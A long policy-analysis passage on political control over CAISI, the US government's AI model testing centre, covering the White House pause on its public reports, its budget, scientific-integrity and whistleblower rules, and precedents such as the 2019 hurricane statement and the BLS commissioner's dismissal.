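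A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Lutnick had reportedly invited him and another man to co-manage CAISI.

The Journal's unnamed sources linked the pause to fears that people could misuse advanced models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing and share its results within the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Asked for comment, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called Trump's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" and did not address the instruction.

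Several later accounts repeat that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing, but not all of them are independent. Budd's letter cites the Journal, and Khanna's cites both the Journal and Transformer. The claim fits the published executive order, which makes security officials responsible for sharing results. But the order covers assessments of cyber capability under the new classified process, and CAISI also reports on other subjects, such as cost and mathematics, so someone would have had to extend the secrecy to that work.

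The new arrangement has weaknesses even if secrecy is necessary. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. Liu proposed having federally funded research centres check the standards. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, pointed out that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third. This cut makes it harder to argue that the White House passed over CAISI simply because other agencies had more capacity.

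Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June and sent Lutnick only a copy. He agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued in part that CAISI had shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones. The administration's allies therefore had a reason to want the reports, or at least those about China, available again.

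### What CAISI published after June 2026

The publication dates on NIST's website show no general halt and no other sign of the order. Between its renaming and the Journal's article, CAISI published three reports on particular models, in September, December and May. In the hundred days after the article, it published three more, on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The GLM-5.2 report came 77 days after the DeepSeek V4 report, a shorter gap than the 140 days between the V4 report and the one before it.

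The Associated Press reported on 8 November, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research". This is not literally true, because CAISI had published the GLM-5.3 assessment seven weeks earlier and released draft guidance on 24 November. The same story dates Congress's first questions to August, but Budd had written in June. In an August letter, Khanna asked why the administration had blocked CAISI's reports and quoted at length from a report that CAISI had published in July.

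The pause may have been real but short, though the timing makes this less likely. Officials had reportedly tied the pause to carrying out the executive order, and the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports came out in July. The White House did not finalise the order's voluntary testing framework until August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

More likely, the order never covered Chinese models, or officials made exceptions for them. CAISI held the finished GLM-5.2 assessment for nine days, long enough for someone outside CAISI to approve it. The UK AISI and CAISI report on Kimi K3 appeared only a week after the model's launch, so any approval must have been quick.

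An exception for Chinese models is hard to reconcile with the security reason for the order. In September CAISI publicly named the open-weight model that was best at cyberattacks, and anyone could download that model. If such information is too dangerous to publish, it is at least as dangerous when the model is Chinese. Commercial confidentiality explains the exception better, since American companies give CAISI unreleased models in confidence and Z.ai does not. A political preference for publishing bad news only about China would also explain it better, though the news in those reports was not all bad.

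CAISI does not appear to have published an assessment of any American model after June 2026. NIST's list contains none. The list is incomplete, since it omits the May notice, but a government report on a leading American model would have attracted attention, and neither Khanna nor the Associated Press mentioned one.

This absence is weak evidence of the June order's effect, because CAISI had not published such an assessment in the twelve months before the order either. The order can't have started the practice, though it may have kept CAISI from changing it.

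British practice shows that findings about American models can reach the public without driving the companies away. Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered, and none that CAISI had. The developers published these findings themselves, so CAISI could report what it finds to the companies and let them disclose it, without issuing its own report.

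### An unpublished judgement about Anthropic's models

CAISI reached at least one unfavourable conclusion about an American company, Anthropic, in June 2026. The Commerce Department, citing national security, had made Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models, according to Straight Arrow News. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had fixed the problem. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged the changes inadequate and that Anthropic had to make more (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). The models returned on 1 July.

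Anthropic's account was more favorable. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, the company said that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since safeguards may be strong in general and still fail against a particular attack. But CAISI published no report, so the public has only an anonymous official's account of its criticism and the company's account of its praise. Interested parties can still use unpublished findings politically if they are free to describe them as they like.

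The episode is some evidence that CAISI's superiors do not mute its findings to please the technology industry. By the official's account, CAISI's judgement helped delay a major American product. Transformer reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles were meanwhile pressing the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. However, the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic, so criticising its models was less risky than criticising those of a favoured company. Transformer also concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which contradicts the official's account.

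### The moves towards the White House

By October CAISI had its new name, which replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The new term soon appeared in its technical work. NIST's website lists the draft guidance of 24 November as *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" means the extra ability a model gives someone, for example to do harm. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, so the title could confuse readers, but it doesn't change how anyone measures uplift. NIST is inviting public comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

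The Information reported on 12 October that, under a White House plan, three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Information did not name the three officials, and Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment.

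Four weeks later the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials "recently were asked to informally report" to a White House office, which the AP did not name. Its two sources had left the government but knew of the continuing discussions. This reporting arrangement may have been a partial version of the October plan. The White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISI.

A formal transfer of oversight of CAISI to the White House would require paperwork that Congress or a court could examine, and it would make someone there answerable for CAISI's work. Under an informal arrangement, the NIST director remains responsible on paper, while a White House official can ask to see a draft, suggest a change or advise against publishing. These requests may leave no written record.

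Cairncross's office has also been secretive about the rules for testing. CBS News found that the White House had still not published its voluntary framework in September. That month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the framework. Cairncross's office later refused in a letter to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The letter concerns the framework, not CAISI's findings, but it is stronger evidence that the office withholds information about AI testing than an anonymous remark is.

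### The budget

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because the center also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. About a third of that year's money therefore came from a loan, which the executive branch can decline to repeat.

UK AISI has a far larger budget than CAISI and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, while Transformer, which included the loan in CAISI's funding, put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Both estimates imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

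CAISI's small budget gives the officials above it influence over what it studies. If CAISI divided $15 million equally among its sixteen assignments in the Action Plan, each would receive less than $1 million. It cannot do all of them well, so an official who insists on a quick report about a new Chinese model also delays other work. The official doesn't need to threaten anyone to do this, and it would look like ordinary management.

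There is no report that anyone threatened CAISI's funding because of a finding. Lutnick could not cut the appropriation on his own, and some in Congress want to raise it. The bill the House Science Committee approved in June would authorise $20 million, the most the spending rules allowed, and another draft bill proposes $100 million. Authorising money does not provide it, so CAISI would still depend on Congress to appropriate funds each year.

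OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to fund and strengthen the institute. The company has good reasons to want a competent government tester, but CAISI may hesitate to criticise AI companies if it relies on their lobbying for its budget.

### The case for closer White House control

Some of the administration's explanation is convincing. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computers, or a description of the safeguards that failed, could help attackers. Administrations of both parties classify such material. Coordination also seems to have been poor. Within about two months, the Commerce Department replaced its new CAISI director and took down an announcement of agreements with three major companies, while another office considered assigning similar tests to the Pentagon.

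Being closer to the president might also give CAISI's findings more weight. Its tests reportedly had little effect on the decision about Anthropic's models while officials with better access to Trump fought over it. The Associated Press noted the argument that moving closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the British prime minister's AI adviser, so closeness to a head of government doesn't prove interference.

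None of this requires White House officials to decide what CAISI publishes. They could read the full classified results while CAISI published a summary without the dangerous details, as it did for GLM-5.3. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Such experts can also work for a White House office, but they need to be able to publish findings it dislikes.

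It is also unclear which findings the White House would want, because a report that made Chinese models look dangerous would have pleased some officials and advisers and annoyed others. According to Straight Arrow News, the NSA and Cairncross's office had considered a public warning about Chinese AI companies, and the Commerce Department had considered restricting Americans' access to their software. Officials who feared harm to innovation blocked these ideas. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, argued that the push for restrictions mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic.

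### Whether anyone changed a result

The evidence for control over release is fairly strong but incomplete. The executive order explicitly lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments from the new classified process. The account of the instruction to CAISI itself comes from anonymous sources, but the White House had several chances to deny it and did not. A senator from the president's party took it seriously enough to ask for a change.

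There is no comparable evidence of control over results. The Associated Press reported that critics worried findings "could be altered or muted" in the future, and the former officials it quoted described a reporting arrangement but no changed score. Anonymous officials have told journalists about the order to stop publishing, the invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross, and the rejection of Anthropic's first fixes, so they might also have disclosed a falsified number if they knew of one.

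Their silence is only modestly reassuring, because a White House official could persuade CAISI to drop a benchmark or soften a sentence and the people involved might regard it as normal editing. The closer arrangement is also so recent that CAISI had published no model assessment under it by late November, and the earlier reports cannot show how it works. Khanna gave Lutnick until 1 September to justify the removal of the directors, the deleted notice and the block on publication, but did not ask whether anyone had changed a finding.

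## Rules that protect government science, and cases that tested them

No CAISI employee has publicly reported an altered finding, but that is stronger evidence that none was altered if staff can object without risking their jobs. A scientist who received an improper order could turn to the scientific integrity policies of NIST and the Commerce Department, to whistleblower law or to the department's inspector general. The administration has changed both integrity policies since 2025.

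### NIST's integrity policy

NIST's policy was strongest in 2024, when its *Scientific Integrity Program* banned political interference in the "design, conduct, management, evaluation, and reporting" of research. The order bound political appointees as well as staff. Press officers could not ask scientists to present findings less accurately. Reviewers could not suppress results or delay them unreasonably, and scientists could check the scientific content of any document that relied heavily on their work. The order therefore covered four of the five points of influence, but it left the choice of question to superiors, who had "legitimate obligations in setting research priorities".

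*NIST Scientific Integrity Program* (Andrews and Zwolak, 2024) lists five concerns raised through the complaint procedure in the year to September 2024. Two alleged that undue influence had delayed approvals, but NIST found other causes for both delays. The low number of concerns could mean that interference was rare or that staff rarely reported it.

The 2024 order did not last, because in May 2025 Trump told agencies to return to the integrity policies they had at the end of his first term. *A Not So Happy Anniversary* (Barbati-Dajches, 2026), a review for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that NIST had done so. The older policy, NIST's *Scientific Integrity* (2019), forbids the alteration or suppression of valid research "by NIST management or by individual NIST scientists". It also forbids non-scientific interference in reporting results, but does not mention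 the secretary's office or the White House.

That rule has exceptions for national security and proprietary information. Both could apply to CAISI's tests of unreleased American models, so a superior could withhold those findings without breaking the rule. The exceptions would be harder to use for a Chinese model that anyone can download.

When NIST updated its website in August 2025, it still named Andrews, its scientific integrity officer, as the contact for allegations. But the restored 2019 order has no complaint procedure, so it does not say what she must do with an allegation.

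### The order on "Gold Standard Science"

Trump's order of 23 May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, sets nine standards for federal research, including that it be reproducible, open about error and free of conflicts of interest. These are ordinary scientific principles, and the dispute is mainly about who enforces them. Complaints previously went to integrity officers, agency employees who usually stayed on when presidents changed. Under the order, each agency head picks a senior appointee to oversee the process. That appointee can have scientific information corrected and refer cases to personnel officials for discipline.

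An official who can correct a finding can also change it for political reasons. Suppose CAISI reports that a Chinese model is four months behind, and an appointee decides that the estimate understates the uncertainty. Staff might have to write "four to ten months" instead. That could be a fair correction or political interference, and the appointee would decide which.

The administration argued that the order protects scientists, and promised in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) to consider dissenting views and shield employees who hold "alternative scientific opinions". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser whom Lutnick reportedly invited to help manage CAISI, defended the order in the journal *Science*, according to Taylor's *Ruse or Reform?* (2025). He wrote that people appointed to represent the public should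 help direct publicly funded research, and that democratic government needed protection from "the excessive influence of the scientific establishment". He did not directly answer the criticism of the enforcement process. He makes a good case for letting appointees choose what agencies study, but gives no reason to let them correct the findings.

In the same journal, David Michaels and Wendy Wagner wrote that the order lets appointees "override conclusions and interpretations of government scientists". The Center for Open Science's *COS Statement on Restoring Gold Standard Science Executive Order* added that an appointee's personal assessment would undermine the peer review that the order demands. The Office of Rep. Tonko's *Letter to President Trump Re Restoring Gold Standard Science* overstated the case when it warned that political staff could impose discipline, because the order only lets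 them forward cases.

Holden Thorp, the journal's editor-in-chief, thought it logical to fear misuse of the order, but he also blamed scientists' own "sluggishness and defensiveness" about errors. The White House quoted his criticism of scientists in a press release. Days later, Taylor reported, Thorp called the administration hypocritical for citing fake studies in a report on vaccines.

The nine standards could help people check CAISI's work. Under a strict reading, CAISI would have to publish who wrote its list of Communist Party talking points and how it graded the answers. The Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025) also endorses registering study plans before research begins. CAISI could register its choice of benchmarks in the same way.

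### How a complaint works since August 2026

The Commerce Department adopted its own integrity policy on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. The policy required an integrity officer in every bureau and contained rules on diversity. The department had paused it by August 2025 and expected to replace it by the end of the year, but its *Updates*, a list of directives, dates the new version to 19 August 2026. CAISI published five of its six reports on Chinese models during the pause.

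Under the Department of Commerce's new policy, *Scientific Integrity* (2026), bureaus that have their own complaint procedures keep using them. Other complaints go in writing to the department's integrity officer, who is designated by the secretary and reports to the deputy secretary. The officer has 14 days to decide whether to investigate. If so, the officer picks a committee of five employees: a senior chair, a lawyer and three experts in the subject. The committee has 120 days to investigate and 30 more to report, and the officer then has seven days to rule. The process can take 171 days, and the AI model in question may well be obsolete by then.

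A panel with relevant expertise examines the evidence, which is better than the critics of Trump's order feared. But the officer chooses the panel and makes the final decision. If the secretary has not designated an officer, the deputy secretary, a political appointee, fills the role or picks someone else.

| | NIST order of 2024 | NIST order of 2019, restored in 2025 | Commerce policy of August 2026 |
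|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | NIST staff and political appointees | NIST employees and associates | Everyone in the department who conducts, manages or handles science, including appointees |
| Political interference | Defined and banned | General rule against political bias | No specific clause |
| Who hears a complaint | NIST's integrity officer; someone outside NIST if its leaders are involved | Not stated | The bureau, or the department's integrity officer; the inspector general if the accused works directly under the secretary or deputy secretary |
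| Consequences | Correction of the record and administrative action | Not stated | Correction of the record; penalties from a written warning to dismissal |

An official who changed a CAISI score would clearly violate the new policy, which defines falsification as changing or omitting results so that the record is inaccurate. It is less clear whether the policy forbids dropping a benchmark for political reasons or refusing to publish a report. The policy also applies only to people at the Commerce Department, so if a White House official told CAISI's staff to leave something out, it would cover anyone in the department who carried out the instruction but not the official who gave it.

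### Whistleblowers and the inspector general

Federal law forbids agencies from punishing employees who report a violation of law, an abuse of authority or a serious danger to public safety. In 2012 Congress extended this protection to people who expose censorship of research, if they reasonably believe the censorship would lead to any of these. An employee who reported a falsified evaluation score could well be protected, but one who disputed whether an evaluation should include a mathematics contest probably would not be, even if an official left it out for political reasons.

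The protection is also narrower for classified work. An employee may take classified information to an inspector general but not to a newspaper. Trump's June 2026 order on classified testing therefore reduces what CAISI's staff can lawfully disclose in public.

Employees who suffer retaliation can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, an investigative agency, and appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Trump dismissed the special counsel in February 2025, and the board lacked enough members to decide appeals for much of that year. Employees could still file cases, but those who had lost their salaries might wait months for a ruling.

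The Commerce Department's inspector general can demand documents, question officials and report to Congress, but cannot overrule the secretary or dismiss anyone. In January 2025, Trump removed more than a dozen inspectors general across the government without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate those who sued.

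### The hurricane statement of 2019

The closest precedent comes from the same department. On 1 September 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the United States, Trump tweeted that Alabama and other states would probably be hit harder than expected. About twenty minutes later, the National Weather Service's office in Birmingham, Alabama, told the public that the state would see no impact, according to Gustafson's *Request for Information Pursuant to the Inspector General Act of 1978* (2019). Trump later showed reporters a map on which someone had apparently extended the danger area into Alabama with a marker pen, as SpacePolicyOnline recounted in *Commerce IG Slams Department Officials for Sharpiegate, Congress Wants Answers*.

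The White House wanted the government's weather agency to support the president, so the acting White House chief of staff went to the office of Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary. On 6 September the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Commerce agency that includes the Weather Service, rebuked the Birmingham office in an unsigned statement. NOAA complained that the forecasters had spoken "in absolute terms" that did not match the probabilities in the best forecasts (quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report details political pressure in Sharpiegate*).

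This was control over how the forecasts were presented, since the forecasts themselves did not change. The statement's criticism had some basis, because a small probability still means some risk. But NOAA used that technical point to defend a claim that the forecasts did not support. Dorian had no major effect in Alabama and came ashore about 600 miles away, in North Carolina.

Nothing stopped NOAA from issuing the statement. Neil Jacobs, then its acting head, told investigators that he "definitely felt like our jobs were on the line". The pressure worked even though nobody had told him he would be fired. CAISI's head has no more legal protection than Jacobs had.

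The day after the statement, Peggy Gustafson, the Commerce Department's inspector general, ordered officials to preserve their documents. In *Evaluation of NOAA's September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (June 2020), she traced the request from the White House through the secretary's office and concluded that the department had shown "poor judgment in exercising its authority over NOAA". She also warned of lasting damage to public trust in the Weather Service, according to CNN's *Watchdog blasts Commerce Department for siding with Trump over erroneous Hurricane Dorian* (2020).

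Gustafson complained to Ross that the department had "delayed, thwarted" her report by claiming privilege without saying which passages it covered, according to KSL's *Watchdog says govt blocking report on Trump-hurricane flap*. The department denied blocking the report, which was published on 9 July 2020, ten months after the storm.

NOAA separately commissioned a study, which found that Jacobs and the agency's communications director had broken its integrity policy. The study covered the two NOAA officials who gave in to pressure, but not the people in the White House and the secretary's office who had pressed them. Jacobs kept his post despite the finding, and in October 2025 the Senate confirmed him as head of NOAA, on Trump's nomination.

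### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the Labor Department, reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also lowered its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. The bureau routinely revises its estimates as more employers answer its survey, but these revisions were unusually large. Within hours Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed, without producing evidence, that the figures had been "rigged" to make him look bad.

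Trump wanted better numbers, or at least someone to blame for bad ones. He did not alter the report, which was already public. Firing McEntarfer could influence only later results, by showing her successors and their staff that they might lose their jobs over an unwelcome figure. Her four-year term did not protect her, because the law allows a president to remove a commissioner before it ends.

Her deputy, William Wiatrowski, took over as acting commissioner, and the bureau still published unwelcome figures, which suggests it had not begun to manufacture good news. Five weeks later, it reported just 22,000 new jobs for August. It also revised June again, from a small gain to a loss of 13,000, the first monthly fall since 2020.

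A larger revision in September is weaker evidence of the bureau's independence. The bureau estimated that the economy had 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than previously reported. This was bad news about the economy, but most of the period covered was under Biden, and the White House used the revision to argue that the bureau had been unreliable all along.

The way the bureau works helps explain why the dismissal had so little visible effect. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed as commissioner in his first term, called the dismissal groundless and said that the commissioner sees the monthly figures only after staff have completed them. Many career employees handle the data, using methods the bureau publishes. Outsiders can also compare its estimates with state unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly all jobs and which the bureau uses for its annual correction.

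Trump then nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation. Antoni had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report, which would have been a form of control over its release. Economists of differing politics objected to his qualifications, and the White House withdrew the nomination in September. In January 2026, Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau.

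No inquiry comparable to Gustafson's established how Trump reached his decision. The Labor Department's inspector general opened a review in September 2025, but it concerned the bureau's trouble collecting data and its large revisions. These real problems made the accusation of rigging easier to believe.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British case is the closest to CAISI in subject. In February 2025, four months before Lutnick's similar renaming, then technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). His department announced that the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle tied the change to the government's plan for economic growth, but critics suspected that he also wanted to please Washington.

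Kyle openly changed which questions the institute studies, so nobody had to investigate who gave the order. No rule prevented him, because the institute is part of the department he led at the time. The change removed bias, a subject the institute had worked on. Its early work tested whether models' career advice varied with a young person's background. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that harm from biased systems would now get less attention.

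The institute's later work shows that it kept some room to study politics and speech, despite their sensitivity. In December 2025 its researchers and their university colleagues published a study in Science on whether chatbots can change people's political opinions. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part, and the researchers tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues. They found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. However, bias is not among the main topics of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a survey of the institute's results published the same month.

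UK AISI has also kept publishing unfavourable findings about models from the American companies whose cooperation it needs. The *Trends Report* says its testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. UK AISI also published its 2026 findings on the hacking ability of new American models, whereas CAISI has published nothing comparable.

The British record therefore suggests that a minister can narrow an institute's agenda without dictating its results. This is only partly reassuring about CAISI, because Kyle told the British institute which subjects to drop but did not name a country whose models it should find fault with. Britain also has less at stake in a contest between American and Chinese developers, although its government seeks investment from American technology companies.

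### What carries over to model testing

The hurricane case applies most directly to CAISI. The White House acted through the commerce secretary's office, which also oversees CAISI, and needed only a press statement. Lutnick's announcement of the DeepSeek report also went beyond the findings, though he put his name to it and did not rebuke the testers. In 2019 the storm's path soon made clear who was right, but CAISI's results can be checked only if outsiders rerun the tests.

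CAISI is less resilient to political interference than the labour bureau. It is small, so a superior who wanted to change a result would need the cooperation of far fewer people. Its director can also see a report while staff are still deciding what it should contain. And it has nothing like the insurance records that eventually reveal errors in a jobs estimate.

Official statistics have two further defences. The government announces the dates of its main economic releases well in advance, so a missing one is obvious. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, the bureau could not survey households for October and published no unemployment rate for that month, and economists knew at once what was missing and why. The jobs series also goes back to 1939, so a sudden improvement would stand out against both decades of earlier data and private surveys.

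These protections reveal interference more reliably than they prevent it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), restricting the methods that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis may use to protect people's privacy. It steers them away from adding small random errors to published figures and towards rounding, grouping or withholding the figures. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* treated the balance between accuracy and confidentiality as a legitimate policy choice, but noted that the order also prescribes a method. The department that houses CAISI thus gave its statistical agencies written instructions on the design of their statistics.

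*Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)*, by the Association of Public Data Users, reported that the order soon delayed the American Community Survey indefinitely. Many people use that survey and knew when to expect it.

CAISI's reports have no such calendar. They came out between six days and about five months apart, and CAISI changed its benchmarks between them. The test of party talking points disappeared after two reports, and because no third result was scheduled, outsiders had no missed release to notice. A long unbroken series may be impossible, since models soon become too capable for the tests. But CAISI could retest a fixed group of American and Chinese models every six months and run the old and new benchmarks side by side whenever it replaces one. If it announced the release dates in advance, outsiders would know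 about a missing report on the day it was due.
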